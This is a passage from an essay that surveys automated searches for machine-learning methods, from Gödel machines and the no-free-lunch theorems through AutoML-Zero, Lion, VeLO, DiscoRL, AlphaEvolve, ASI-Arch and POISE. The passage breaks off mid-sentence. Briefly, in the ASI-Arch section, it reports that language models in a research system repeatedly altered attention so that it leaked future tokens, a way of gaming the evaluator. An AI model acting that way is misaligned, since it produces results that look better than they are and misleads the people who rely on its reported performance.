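If tests take too long, a machine might instead try to prove that a change is an improvement, since checking a finished proof is usually quick. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an extreme case of slow testing. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole lifetime, fully testing one way of behaving takes a lifetime, so the machine could test only one.

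A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the costs and rewards of what it does, and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. Its goal is a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards $r$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

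$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. In principle, the machine could therefore get rid of the huge constants built into Levin's and Hutter's fixed procedures.

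Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is "globally optimal" in a limited sense. If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching for other rewrites, so a proof that switching now is better must take into account every rewrite it might find by waiting. Provided that its axioms are consistent and true, the machine therefore cannot accept a small gain that prevents a larger one later. The theorem does not guarantee that the new code is the best program that exists, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite, since it holds even for a machine that never changes its code.

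Logic limits what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some real improvements. In practice, it would run into trouble well before reaching that limit. It may be easy to prove that a subroutine twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to install. But proving that a new architecture will predict unseen text better would require axioms about what people write, which nobody has.

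Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". The history of machine learning suggests otherwise, since people adopted the Transformer because it did better in experiments, without a proof that it would. A Gödel machine could also run experiments and reason about the results with probabilities. But it would need an assumption about how results on a small model relate to results on a large one, and would then have to prove something about the expected gain. Most of the difficulty would be in choosing that assumption. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system that rewrites its own code, uses tests instead of proofs.

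### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as the no-free-lunch theorems make clear. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set $X$ of candidates and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. A problem $f$ gives each candidate a score, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. A search algorithm $a$ looks at the scores so far and picks a candidate it has not yet tried. Write $d_m^y$ for the list of scores after $m$ different candidates. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

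$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

In other words, across all possible problems, every algorithm produces any given list of scores equally often.

For example, if three candidates each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. An algorithm that tests two of the candidates will find at least one 1 in exactly six of the eight problems, whatever order it tests them in, even if it uses the first score to choose the next candidate. When every problem counts equally, the first score gives no information about the others.

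Similar theorems hold for learning from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if every possible labelling of the data is equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples in a two-way classification task. Under that assumption, a child who had seen a thousand dogs would have no better than an even chance of recognising the next one.

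The world is not like that. Long strings of random bits almost never have a description much shorter than themselves, and the chance that one can be shortened by 100 bits is at most $2^{-99}$. Real data can be shortened by far more than this because they contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even in unfamiliar settings. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Even untrained language models, whose weights were random, tended towards simpler sequences of numbers. One learner can therefore do well across a wide range of real problems, and another could do better still.

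Wolpert does not think this gets rid of the theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he points out that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities $P(f)$ of the problems it is used on. We can know that these probabilities are uneven without knowing which algorithm matches them, and a preference for simple patterns is itself an assumption about the world. He imagines a scientist who compares several learning methods on held-out data and always picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who picks the best.

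Wolpert's logic is right, but it is not a special objection to better learning methods. Anyone who expects future experiments to resemble past ones is making the same kind of assumption, and a search for learning methods can rely on it too. The theorems also leave out computing time. Wolpert and Macready count only how many different candidates an algorithm tests, so their results have no bearing on whether a new method could match an old one's accuracy with a tenth of the compute.

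They do show that a search cannot beat blind guessing on average unless it has some information about which candidates tend to be good. For learning methods, the obvious source of that information is the record of what has worked before.

### The price of a discovery

The value of such information is easy to calculate. If each proposal independently has the same chance of being a real improvement, the average number of proposals before the first success is one divided by the hit rate. So

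$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{\text{cost per trial}}{\text{hit rate}}$$

This is an average number of trials. After that many, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes three times as many. The formula also assumes that the evaluator correctly identifies a good method.

A learning method that takes 300 bits to specify might be around 16 instructions long in a language like the one Real and colleagues used for AutoML-Zero, if each instruction needs 6 bits to choose among 65 operations and about 12 more to select the numbers it uses. Finding it by blind guessing would take about $2^{300}$ trials, or $2 \times 10^{90}$. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits set by physics, might find an extra 200 bits of program in a minute, but that 300 bits would stay out of reach for centuries.

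Now suppose that a proposer has learned enough about machine learning to give this method a probability of $2^{-20}$. It needs about a million samples to find the method. If each test takes ten GPU-hours (hours on one of the processors used for training), the search takes about ten million GPU-hours. That is a third of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so a large company could afford it.

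| Hit rate | Expected trials | GPU-hours, at ten per trial |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-300}$ | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2 \times 10^{91}$ |
| $2^{-40}$ | 1.1 trillion | 11 trillion |
| $2^{-30}$ | 1.1 billion | 11 billion |
| $2^{-20}$ | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| $2^{-10}$ | 1,024 | 10,240 |

The first row slightly understates the chance that blind guessing succeeds, because many programs may express the same method and there may be more than one good method. But even if a billion different 300-bit programs would work, the chance that a guess succeeds rises only to about $2^{-270}$.

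Going from $2^{-300}$ to $2^{-20}$ takes 280 bits of information about the answer, or only 35 characters of text. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this for tasks with a verifier. Past data can double the speed of a search at most once for each bit of information they share with the solution. Familiar ingredients therefore add almost nothing to the search time, while each bit of new choices doubles it. A method made of known techniques plus 20 bits of new choices is the feasible case in the table. One with 60 bits of new choices would take about $10^{18}$ trials, even if it were no longer or more complicated than the first.

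Even this search can become feasible if there are useful intermediate stages. If the 60 new bits came in three stages of 20, with a measurable gain after each, the search would need about three million trials. OOPS benefited from stages in this way on the Hanoi puzzle. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether powerful methods have useful weaker versions, and the answer also affects how much searching it would take to find the powerful ones.

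Experiments on small programs show how much a good proposer can shorten the search. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model up to 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked it for programs that might have produced them. They ran each program and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. There are $10^{20}$ possible programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, yet the model often found the exact rule in a small number of attempts. When the rule was whether a number is prime, the model tried a few crude guesses based on the digits and then wrote the Miller–Rabin test. Neural networks trained directly on the examples often fitted them but failed on longer inputs.

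The Miller–Rabin test, however, dates from the 1970s and appears in many textbooks, so the model only had to recognise that a method it already knew fitted the data. This is good evidence that a trained proposer can give high probability to known methods, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for methods nobody has written down.

People also seem to need few guesses. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) compares models of how people use examples to work out a rule for transforming lists of numbers. A model that tested five proposals from a neural network predicted people's accuracy far better than an older one that searched up to 500,000 programs in a purpose-built language.

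Reducing the compute per test by a factor of 100 helps a search as much as making its proposer 100 times more likely to suggest a good method, which is a gain of less than seven bits. Blind search falls short by hundreds of bits. So whether a search over learning methods is feasible depends mainly on how much probability its proposer places on good ones.

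## Learning rules found by evolution and by gradient descent

Blind guessing is hopeless, so a practical search needs a proposer that uses earlier results to choose new candidates. The two oldest kinds of proposer do this without a language model. An evolutionary proposer copies its best candidates and changes the copies at random. A gradient-based proposer represents the learning rule as a neural network, calculates which small change to the network would improve learners' performance, and makes that change. Both have produced rules that outperform human designs on some tasks, but in every case people had already chosen most of the learning method.

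### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues began some of their AutoML-Zero experiments with random programs and others with empty ones. In each cycle, the search picks a few programs from its population, copies the best of them, mutates the copy and discards the oldest program. A mutation may insert or delete an instruction, randomize one of the program's three parts or change one argument.

The search rediscovered backpropagation on a tiny problem. Each example was a list of eight random numbers, labelled by a small network with random weights. When each candidate program was tested on only one such problem, evolution produced programs that already contained that network's weights and had nothing to learn. When candidates were tested on up to 100 problems with different weights, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them, and evolution produced code to learn the weights.

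Real and colleagues don't report how many candidates this took. They used about 1,000 processor cores, and their runs generally lasted five days. At their top speed, they could have tested some 4 trillion candidates in that time, but the true number must be far lower because many candidates had to train on dozens of problems. Random search found no solution on problems of this kind. Even on linear regression, evolution was about five times as efficient as random search.

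A second experiment had fewer built-in hints. It allowed nearly all the operations and ran on 10,000 cores, using shrunken photographs from a standard collection. The best program from 20 runs told two kinds of object apart in the full-size pictures with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The program used four techniques that were already known: adding noise to its input, multiplying inputs by one another, rescaling its gradients to a fixed length, and predicting with the sum of its weights from every training step. Removing the last of these reduced accuracy the most, by about four percentage points.

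The training tasks largely determined which techniques appeared. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise, which helps to prevent memorisation, but with 800 examples none did. Some programs evolved on small tasks used the length of a vector as their learning rate because it happened to have a suitable value on the shrunken data. These programs did badly on larger data until people found the line responsible and replaced it with an adjustable constant.

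AutoML-Zero searched the widest space of the methods described here, but it found a slightly better version of a kind of network from the 1980s. People had also chosen the program's three-part structure and the loop that fed it labelled examples in advance.

### Lion, an evolved optimiser

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimiser, the part of a learning method that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW was the usual choice for large models. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient (the momentum) and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The search started from AdamW and could use 45 mathematical functions. Starting from nothing would have been much harder. A random search of more than two million programs found nothing close to AdamW.

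Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only about a tenth needed testing, because the rest did the same thing as earlier ones. A test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and the whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". With $g$ for the gradient, $m$ for the momentum and $w$ for a weight, its rule is

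$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda w)$$

$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ gently pulls weights towards zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. The sign function keeps only the direction of $c$, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount. If the momentum is 0.1 and the latest gradient is −0.5, then $c = 0.09 - 0.05 = 0.04$, and the weight still moves the way the momentum points. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one average instead of two.

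People simplified the evolved program to get the rule in this form. The raw program included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful, and it computed the sign by dividing a number by its own absolute value. People also filtered the candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger than the proxy tasks, because programs often kept improving on the proxies while getting worse on larger tasks. In half of 50 runs, this began early in the search.

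Lion matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute on one set of image models, and as little as half on some small language models. Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights trained with Lion predicted text no better at any point in training than those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW, though the finished Lion models did slightly better on other tests.

Optimisers had used the sign of the gradient since at least 1993. Lion improves on this familiar kind of rule by averaging gradients over about ten times as many steps as usual while still giving extra weight to the latest one. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based steps, combined with terms from Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on. That makes it less likely that Lion was a fluke, although the search scored its candidates on training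 runs of only 500 steps. People have since adjusted Lion by hand. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the sign function with a smooth curve, because the function's abrupt jump can stop some models from converging.

### VeLO and later learned optimisers

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network as the optimiser instead of a formula. The network takes in gradients and other statistics of the training run and outputs the change to each weight. Within it, a tiny network handles each weight, and a larger one, an LSTM, tracks each block of weights and sets the tiny networks' own weights.

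Training VeLO involved altering its weights slightly at random, using each altered version to train a model from start to finish, and shifting VeLO towards the versions that ended with lower error. The process was repeated over a huge range of small tasks, including training other learned optimisers. It took about 4,000 TPU-months, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate was roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

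On a test set of 83 small tasks, VeLO beat Adam on every one, even though Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many training steps to match VeLO. VeLO had also learned to start with small updates, enlarge them, and shrink them again towards the end of training, a schedule that people normally set by hand.

These test tasks resembled the ones it had trained on, and VeLO did worse on unfamiliar ones. It underperformed well-tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, despite using four times as much data per step. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023)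 notes that VeLO is also inconvenient because the user must specify the length of the training run in advance.

Later tests fit this pattern. *PyLO* (2025) found VeLO competitive with Adam over 150,000 steps, a length within its training range, while a newer learned optimiser trained only on shorter runs soon went wrong.

The most striking successor is Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks at a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights without becoming unstable. On that model it did better than VeLO and a tuned AdamW, and was competitive with Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser.

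The improvement came largely from reducing what the learned part controls. VeLO chose its own step sizes, but Celo2 requires the user to set them. Celo2 also rescales the learned network's output to a standard size, uses a technique from Muon that evens out the size of an update across directions, and uses AdamW for some of the weights. The learned rule works without the Muon technique and AdamW, but it does worse. Celo2 therefore shows that a search can find a good rule with very little compute if people design most of it, but it is weak evidence that a search could succeed without that help.

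Even this recipe may not work for every design. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which also trained its optimisers on four tiny image tasks, found that they generalised less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed optimisers. All these learned optimisers need backpropagation to compute a gradient first. They improve how that gradient is used, but don't change the architecture, objective or data.

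### DiscoRL: a network that sets the targets

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for a search to improve on existing algorithms. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards. Goldie, Wang and colleagues note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) that people have often adapted reinforcement learning algorithms from other kinds of learning, even though these algorithms suit it poorly.

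A hand-designed rule usually gives the agent a target. In DQN, a well-known rule from 2015, the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring. The target for that estimate is the reward the agent has just received plus its own estimate, slightly discounted, of the reward that will follow from the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a search could find alternatives to such basic ideas, and a rule trained in simple grid worlds also worked on Atari games.

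DiscoRL, a larger project from Google DeepMind that appeared in *Nature* in 2025, replaces the formula for the target with a neural network, the meta-network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain that each agent outputs its policy (the probability it gives to each action) along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network reads a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives a simplified version of what the agent minimises:

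$$\text{loss}(\theta) = E\Big[\sum_{u \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat u, u_\theta) + \text{aux}(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's weights, and $u$ stands in turn for the policy $\pi$ and the predictions without assigned meanings, $y$ and $z$. The hat marks the meta-network's target for each output, and $D$ measures the distance between the output and its target. The last term covers two more outputs whose roles people defined, one of which estimates future reward.

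The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, Oh and colleagues trace the effect of its weights $\eta$ on the reward $J$ that agents go on to earn:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx E\left[\nabla_\eta \theta \; \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\right]$$

The meta-gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the meta-network. It is the product of two factors: how a small change to the meta-network would have altered the agent's weights over a series of updates, and how that change in the weights would affect the agent's reward. Many agents in different games supply meta-gradients at once. After the search, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and it can train new agents from scratch.

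### How DiscoRL compared with human-designed rules

A search on 57 Atari games found the first rule, Disco57. It scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The *Paper Notes* summary reports that this was higher than the score of any published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead. The search took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, or about 90 core-months. VeLO took far more compute, at 4,000 TPU-months, though that is not quite the same unit.

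A rule that suits only Atari could still score well on the training games, so results on other games matter more. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It would also have come third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, without using any hints designed for the game.

Oh and colleagues found a second rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the training set. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because ProcGen was now in the training set. But Disco103 also did better on games that neither rule had trained on, reaching human level on Crafter and coming close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban. The second search also used more agents and nearly twice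 as much computing time, so the wider variety of games may not explain all of the improvement.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried to avoid the need for human-made games. He ran DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks, using about 616 GPU-hours. The trained rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games he tested, six of them human-designed, so training on random games can improve a learning rule. But the trained rule lost to DQN on all six human-designed games. His search used less than a hundredth of the agent experience used to train Disco57, so it is unclear whether the random games or the small budget limited the rule's performance.

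Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 on those six games, where it beat DQN on only two, Qbert and Seaquest. The conditions were very different from those it had trained for. His agents were small, read the game's memory instead of the screen, and had 4 million steps to learn, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL's own Atari tests. Even so, a rule with record scores may not beat an older one on a small problem.

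Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, also found that an apparent strength of Disco103 depended on an unequal comparison. Luo reversed the controls partway through Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, but DQN was still training on a large store of experience from before the switch. When both rules had stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better. In a test that rewards long, exact sequences of moves, Disco103 explored no further than DQN or another standard rule.

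Luo also found that agents trained with Disco103 could learn Catch whether he multiplied the rewards by a thousandth or by a thousand. The meta-network keeps a memory throughout an agent's training, and when he kept wiping it, agents no longer coped with the smaller rewards. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 also responds differently from a standard rule when its partners are learning too, and that retuning it does not remove the difference. Disco103 is therefore not simply a known algorithm in another form.

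The predictions without assigned meanings are the closest any of these systems came to a new ingredient. They often spike before a large reward, and they carry information about how varied the agent's future actions will be. They also affect the targets for earlier moments, so DiscoRL arrived at bootstrapping without being given a formula for it. But its agents are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent to earn more reward, and people chose their architecture and the form of their updates. The agents also need a lot of practice. Even if each of those 200 million steps were a single frame, they would take 38 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. DiscoRL is a better rule within a known kind of learning, but it still needs far more data than the brain does.

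### Who chooses the search space

Lion shows how much a search's result depends on the space it covers. Earlier searches for optimisers combined ready-made ingredients such as the gradient and its running average. They could not change how an optimiser keeps that average, so they could not have found Lion, which differs from similar optimisers in exactly that respect. Chen and colleagues found Lion after recognising this limit and removing it.

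A larger space also takes longer to search. Chen and colleagues estimate the number of programs with $l$ statements as

$$n_f^{\,l} \times n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of functions, $n_v$ the number of variables and $n_a$ the average number of inputs to a statement. Suppose there are 45 functions, ten variables and two inputs per statement. Then there are about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ programs of eight statements. Adding a function to the list raises this by about a fifth, but adding a statement to the program multiplies it by 4,500.

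A well-chosen function can therefore make the search much smaller. One of the 45 functions blends two quantities in a given proportion, which is how both AdamW and Lion update their averages. A blend takes about four statements in basic arithmetic, so providing it as a single function shortens the program by three statements and reduces the number of candidates by a factor of about 90 billion. The researchers built their knowledge of optimisers into the search through choices like this one.

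A search that invented such functions would be changing its own search space. Schmidhuber's OOPS did this in a small way when it reused stored programs. Chen and colleagues also tried letting programs define new functions and use loops and conditionals, but saw no improvement and left these features out.

DiscoRL's meta-network can represent a vast range of rules for setting targets and isn't limited to a list of functions. But the meta-gradient changes the network only in small steps that seem to improve reward straight away, so the search could easily miss a method that has no useful weaker version. The meta-network also can't let an agent choose its own games or replace gradient descent, whatever its weights. A language model that writes ordinary code can propose changes to any of these parts, though its training makes some proposals far more likely than others.

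## How language models propose and test new training methods

Researchers listed the permitted operations in advance for the search that found Lion, but a language model can propose changes without such a list. People still choose the program that the search starts from and the evaluator that scores the programs derived from it, and these two choices largely determine what the search can find.

### One cycle of the search

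Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) set the pattern that most later systems follow. A fast Gemini model, built by the company, proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger Gemini model proposes better ones. Automatic tests score each new program, and a database stores the programs and selects which ones the models see next.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, applied this pattern to architectures. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. An ordinary Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, and the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. Each cycle runs as follows:

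1. The system picks a parent from the ten best designs so far, plus four designs from those ranked 11 to 50.
2. It adds three notes from a collection of about 150, which summarise some 100 research papers. It picks notes that address weaknesses in earlier results.
3. A language model reads this material and writes a rationale for a new design together with its code.
4. Other models reject the proposal if it repeats an earlier idea or breaks a rule, for instance by letting the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
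5. The system trains a network with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging model reads the error log and tries to fix it.
6. The evaluator scores the trained network.
7. Another language model compares the result with those of related designs, writes down what seems to have helped, and stores everything for later cycles.

The score is

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

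where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training error and in benchmark results, and $\sigma$ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. $J$ is a language model's rating of the design for qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and novelty. A third of the score is therefore one model's opinion of another model's work.

ASI-Arch also discards any design whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has access to the answers. That assumption is usually right. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which language models several times changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked future tokens. But a far better learning method would also exceed the 10% limit, so ASI-Arch would discard it too. The best design in a later run of only 120 attempts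 had an error 6.4% below DeltaNet's, which is already fairly close to the limit.

### How an archive keeps its variety

A search that always modified its best program would soon produce only variations on one idea. Evolutionary computing has two standard remedies. An island model runs several populations and lets them exchange programs only occasionally. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short program can survive even if longer ones score higher. AlphaEvolve draws on such techniques, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when the program database is full, it ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some.

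Other systems build the variety into the choice of parent. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, pick the stored solution $i$ with the highest value of

$$Q(i) + c\,s\,P(i)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{1+n_i}$$

$Q(i)$ is the best score among the solution's direct children, or its own score if it has none. $P(i)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher, $s$ adjusts for the current range of scores, and $c$ is a constant. $N$ is the number of expansions so far, and $n_i$ is the number for this solution. The second term is a bonus for solutions that the search has rarely expanded. A solution it has never expanded gets ten times the bonus of an equally ranked one it has expanded nine times.

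Si and colleagues use a simpler scheme. In half of the prompts in the second round of their search, they ask the model to combine the strengths of ideas that beat the baseline. In the rest, they show it a random sample of earlier ideas and ask for something completely different. The share of prompts for different ideas shrinks in later rounds.

### A language model as a distribution over methods

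A language model writes code one token at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability that it proposes a particular method is the product of these:

$$P(\text{method} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, \text{context})$$

Suppose a design consists of five choices. If the model makes each one with probability one half, it will produce the design about once in 32 attempts. If the probability of each choice is one in a thousand, it will produce the design about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. The model is therefore likely to propose methods close to published research, and the probability of a design falls rapidly with each unusual choice.

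Generalising from known techniques here means giving a reasonable probability to programs that appear nowhere in the training data. For example, a model that has read about gates (learned switches that control how much of a signal passes) in many kinds of network can put one in a linear-attention layer where nobody has tried it. Most of the five finalists from ASI-Arch are of this sort. One, PathGateFusionNet, uses a gate to set how much of the input it copies and how much it processes. It then divides the processing among a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's own memory.

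Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace where each component of the 1,773 designs came from. It attributed 51.7% of components to the notes on human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither, a category they call originality. Among the best 105 designs, originality accounted for only 6.6%. The successful designs relied mainly on gates and convolutions and seldom used exotic mechanisms, such as those borrowed from physics. The labels are one model's judgement, but they are consistent with the system producing its best designs when it stays close to existing ideas.

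Language models can propose ideas slightly ahead of published research. Si and colleagues gave their models no access to the literature, yet several proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing the last two or three tokens into each position before attention, much like a technique a human researcher had just published. Direct tests of originality are needed to show whether models can go further.

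Yu, Song and colleagues point out in *Large Discovery Models* (2026) that a language model's probabilities measure how plausible a candidate looks, which may not match how well it performs. The search relies on experiments to measure performance, and the results change the context from which the model samples next. A design that was very improbable at the start can therefore become a small, likely edit to an earlier one. In one AlphaEvolve search, 15 successive mutations changed the optimiser, starting weights and objective of a procedure for finding ways to multiply matrices, producing a version that no model would have been likely to write in one attempt.

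There is direct evidence that seeing earlier results helps the model. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of their search using GPT-5 with the same number of independent samples from GPT-5. The two did about equally well in the first round, when the search had no results to show the model, but the search was clearly ahead after that.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's own training

AlphaEvolve has had the clearest effect on a frontier model. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

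These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but none of them is a new learning method. The faster routine computes the same products as before, so the model learns the same things from the same data. This makes the routine unusually easy to evaluate, because a program can check that the answers are still right and then time it. A 1% cut in training time is a compute multiplier of only about 1.01.

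The 15-mutation search came closer because it redesigned a procedure that uses gradient descent. The redesigned procedure found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. But the procedure was searching for an algorithm whose correctness is easy to check, and it did not have to learn from data.

### ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve

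ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and the whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Of the small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these with 340 million weights, and 105 still beat it. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design. The claim that the system's improvement is nearly three times the human one compares their gains over DeltaNet, which were 0.97 points for the system's best network and 0.34 for Mamba2.

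This comparison makes the search look more successful than it was. On the six benchmarks that the system had not used while searching, the same design gained only 0.25 points over DeltaNet, and one of the other finalists was just 0.07 points ahead on the full set. All five finalists also train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need considerably more memory. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so with equal computing time DeltaNet could have trained on at least a fifth more. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search, with 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that makes a fairer comparison by giving less training text to architectures that need more computation.

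Xu and colleagues stress that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This means that the share of experiments that beat a fixed baseline stayed roughly constant. It doesn't show how fast the best design was improving, which would matter for finding a much better method.

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, describe a more general successor to ASI-Arch from the same group. Its main architecture result has the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and benchmark scores as ASI-Arch's, so both papers report the same search. The new results are in other parts of the learning method. Over 300 rounds, the system searched for better ways to train language models by reinforcement learning. Ten candidates beat the baseline on a model with 4 billion weights, and three of them also beat it on a model with 14 billion. The best raised the score on one set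 of olympiad problems from 45.9% to 51.0%.

ASI-Evolve did best at choosing data. It wrote rules for cleaning different categories of web text, such as removing leftover page code and duplicates while keeping technical content. Models with 3 billion weights averaged 44.1% on 18 benchmarks after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2% after training on the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. This fits the argument that much of the recent progress in language models has come from data. To test each candidate set of rules, a language model rated 50 documents before and after cleaning, so the search didn't need a training run for each one.

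### A new algorithm from POISE

A "new algorithm" can be anything from a changed constant to a different principle. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that searches for reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. A Gemini model proposed the algorithms, and POISE used each one to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 maths problems.

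The search started from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem, here eight, and every answer gets a reward $r$. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

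The best algorithm came four generations later. The first descendant limited extreme advantages and scored 48.1 on a weighted average of six benchmarks, where GRPO scored 47.8. The second replaced each group's $\sigma$ with one value for the whole batch, and the score fell to 44.2. The third, AV-GRPO, introduced "analytic-variance scaling" and reached 50.9. It divides by

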